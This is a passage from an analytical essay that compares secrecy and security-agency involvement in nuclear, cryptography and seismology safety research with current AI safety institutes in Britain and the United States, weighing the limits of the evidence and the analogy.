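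Accidents therefore change what gets researched more reliably than how an organisation behaves, and their effect on budgets fades. The Navy seems to know this. SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization* reports Admiral Sullivan's account of an annual training session that reminds every SUBSAFE employee of the loss of *Thresher*.

People also have to know about an accident to learn from it. American engineers learned nothing about their own waste tanks from the Mayak explosion, and the operators at Chernobyl did not learn from the 1975 accident at Leningrad.

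### What nine cases cannot settle

Several of these explanations overlap. The shared-danger explanation becomes part of the mission explanation once we consider the Navy's interest in its ports. The need to be believed opens research only if the audience can check what it is told, and accidents matter most where outsiders can find out about them. Both conditions are nearly the same as the fourth explanation.

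The timing also makes it hard to tell what caused the gains. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee weapons plants in 1988. In 1990 the Drell panel reported on warheads and the United States ratified the threshold test ban. By then the Cold War was ending, Chernobyl was recent and secrecy was loosening. A history from the board cites all three pressures to explain the move towards outside oversight, but nothing in the record shows which mattered most.

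There are also too few cases to tell the explanations apart. Five explanations that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. The nine cases also aren't independent. The AEC was involved in the civilian reactors, the Navy's reactors and the warheads, the NSA was involved in cryptography and computer security, and ARPA was involved in computer security and seismology. Milton Shaw brought the Navy's methods into civilian research.

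The choice of cases is another problem. Historians write about Chernobyl because it exploded and about the seismograph network because it helped to establish plate tectonics. An uneventful defence programme that did adequate safety research for thirty years would probably not be in the table. Almost all the evidence is American, and the main foreign case consists of disasters, so we cannot tell from the table whether secrecy had different effects in, for example, France.

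Closed records could bias the result in either direction. The Department of Defense and Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapons Surety* (1987), the annual report on warhead safety for 1986, was classified Secret and went to the president in numbered copies. Reports like it may contain excellent safety work, or evidence of more accidents like the one at Goldsboro.

Above all, no technology developed both with and without the security agencies, so there is no direct comparison. The cipher standards DES and AES come fairly close to providing one, but twenty years of open research separate them. Genetic engineering is a looser comparison, because American biologists paused some experiments themselves in 1974 and agreed on safety precautions the next year, without a security agency in charge. This shows that scientists can start safety work without one, at least when the field is small.

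More safety research also appears as a gain in the table, but it is not always one. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety investment can increase danger because it encourages competitors to release immature systems sooner.

### What other comparisons suggest

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asked which kinds of governance had worked, not what happened to safety research, so his study is only a partial check. He found that governments control physical things, such as uranium, much more successfully than information. That agrees with the scrutiny column. The AEC could guard its plants and documents, but the NSA failed to contain an idea shared by a few dozen academics. Vermeer urges caution about using encryption as a model for AI, but thinks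 something like the nuclear system might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor.

Critics doubt that nuclear history is such a good guide to AI. Hatz collects their objections: AI is software and therefore hard to detect, private companies lead the work, the technology changes quickly, and there is no agreement about its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Some lessons also rest on a single episode. The philosopher Toby Ord uses Soviet spying at Los Alamos to argue that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind and time would be short. The advice may well be right, but Ord himself warns that there are no direct historical counterfactuals.

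Khlaaf and Myers West reject the parallel between nuclear proliferation and AI because AI supports or automates decisions and is not itself a weapon. Yet they want AI to meet risk standards that grew out of nuclear engineering. These positions are less inconsistent than they sound, because borrowing a method for calculating accident risk requires much less similarity between the technologies than comparing their arms races does. The same reasoning applies to the five explanations, which concern how agencies treat unwelcome information. There is no obvious reason why that should depend on whether the information is about uranium or software.

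RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* observes that nuclear energy's prospects looked as uncertain to the people who designed its international rules as AI's do now. The nuclear cases seem clearer partly because we know how they ended.

### A provisional place for AI

Britain and the United States need separate rows.

| Case | Money for safety research | Outside scrutiny | Priorities | Evidence |
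|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in Britain | Roughly flat for the institute, with new grants for alignment | Still publishes | Mostly kept, with more on crime and defence | Mixed |
| AI in the United States | $10 million a year for the civilian centre; the NSA's spending is unknown | Centre told in June 2026 to stop publishing its model reviews | Hacking and other misuse first | Weak |

The American case fits the mission explanation. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the job of leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. That job centres on what a model can do, and studying what it tends to do unasked is at best implied.

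Access is shrinking too. The Office of Senator Budd notes that under the June order the NSA's director decides when AI developers and researchers may see the results of the classified tests. The centre still publishes some work, however. NIST lists draft guidance on measuring how much AI improves people's performance, open for comment until February 2027, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released two months after officials told the centre to stop publishing its reviews. If the government is still willing to publish about a rival's models, it may be doing so because it needs to be believed, but only where the findings suit it.

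Accidents have had some effect. After the break-ins of July 2026, which happened during the training and testing of AI, the centre issued practices for handling incidents in that setting. Its budget had not grown by November, although ABC News reports that OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had asked policymakers to increase the centre's funding.

Both rows could change quickly. In 1967, the row for civilian reactors would have shown a budget of about $30 million a year and a new plan to test emergency cooling by 1971. The budget cuts began in 1968, and the test took place in 1978.
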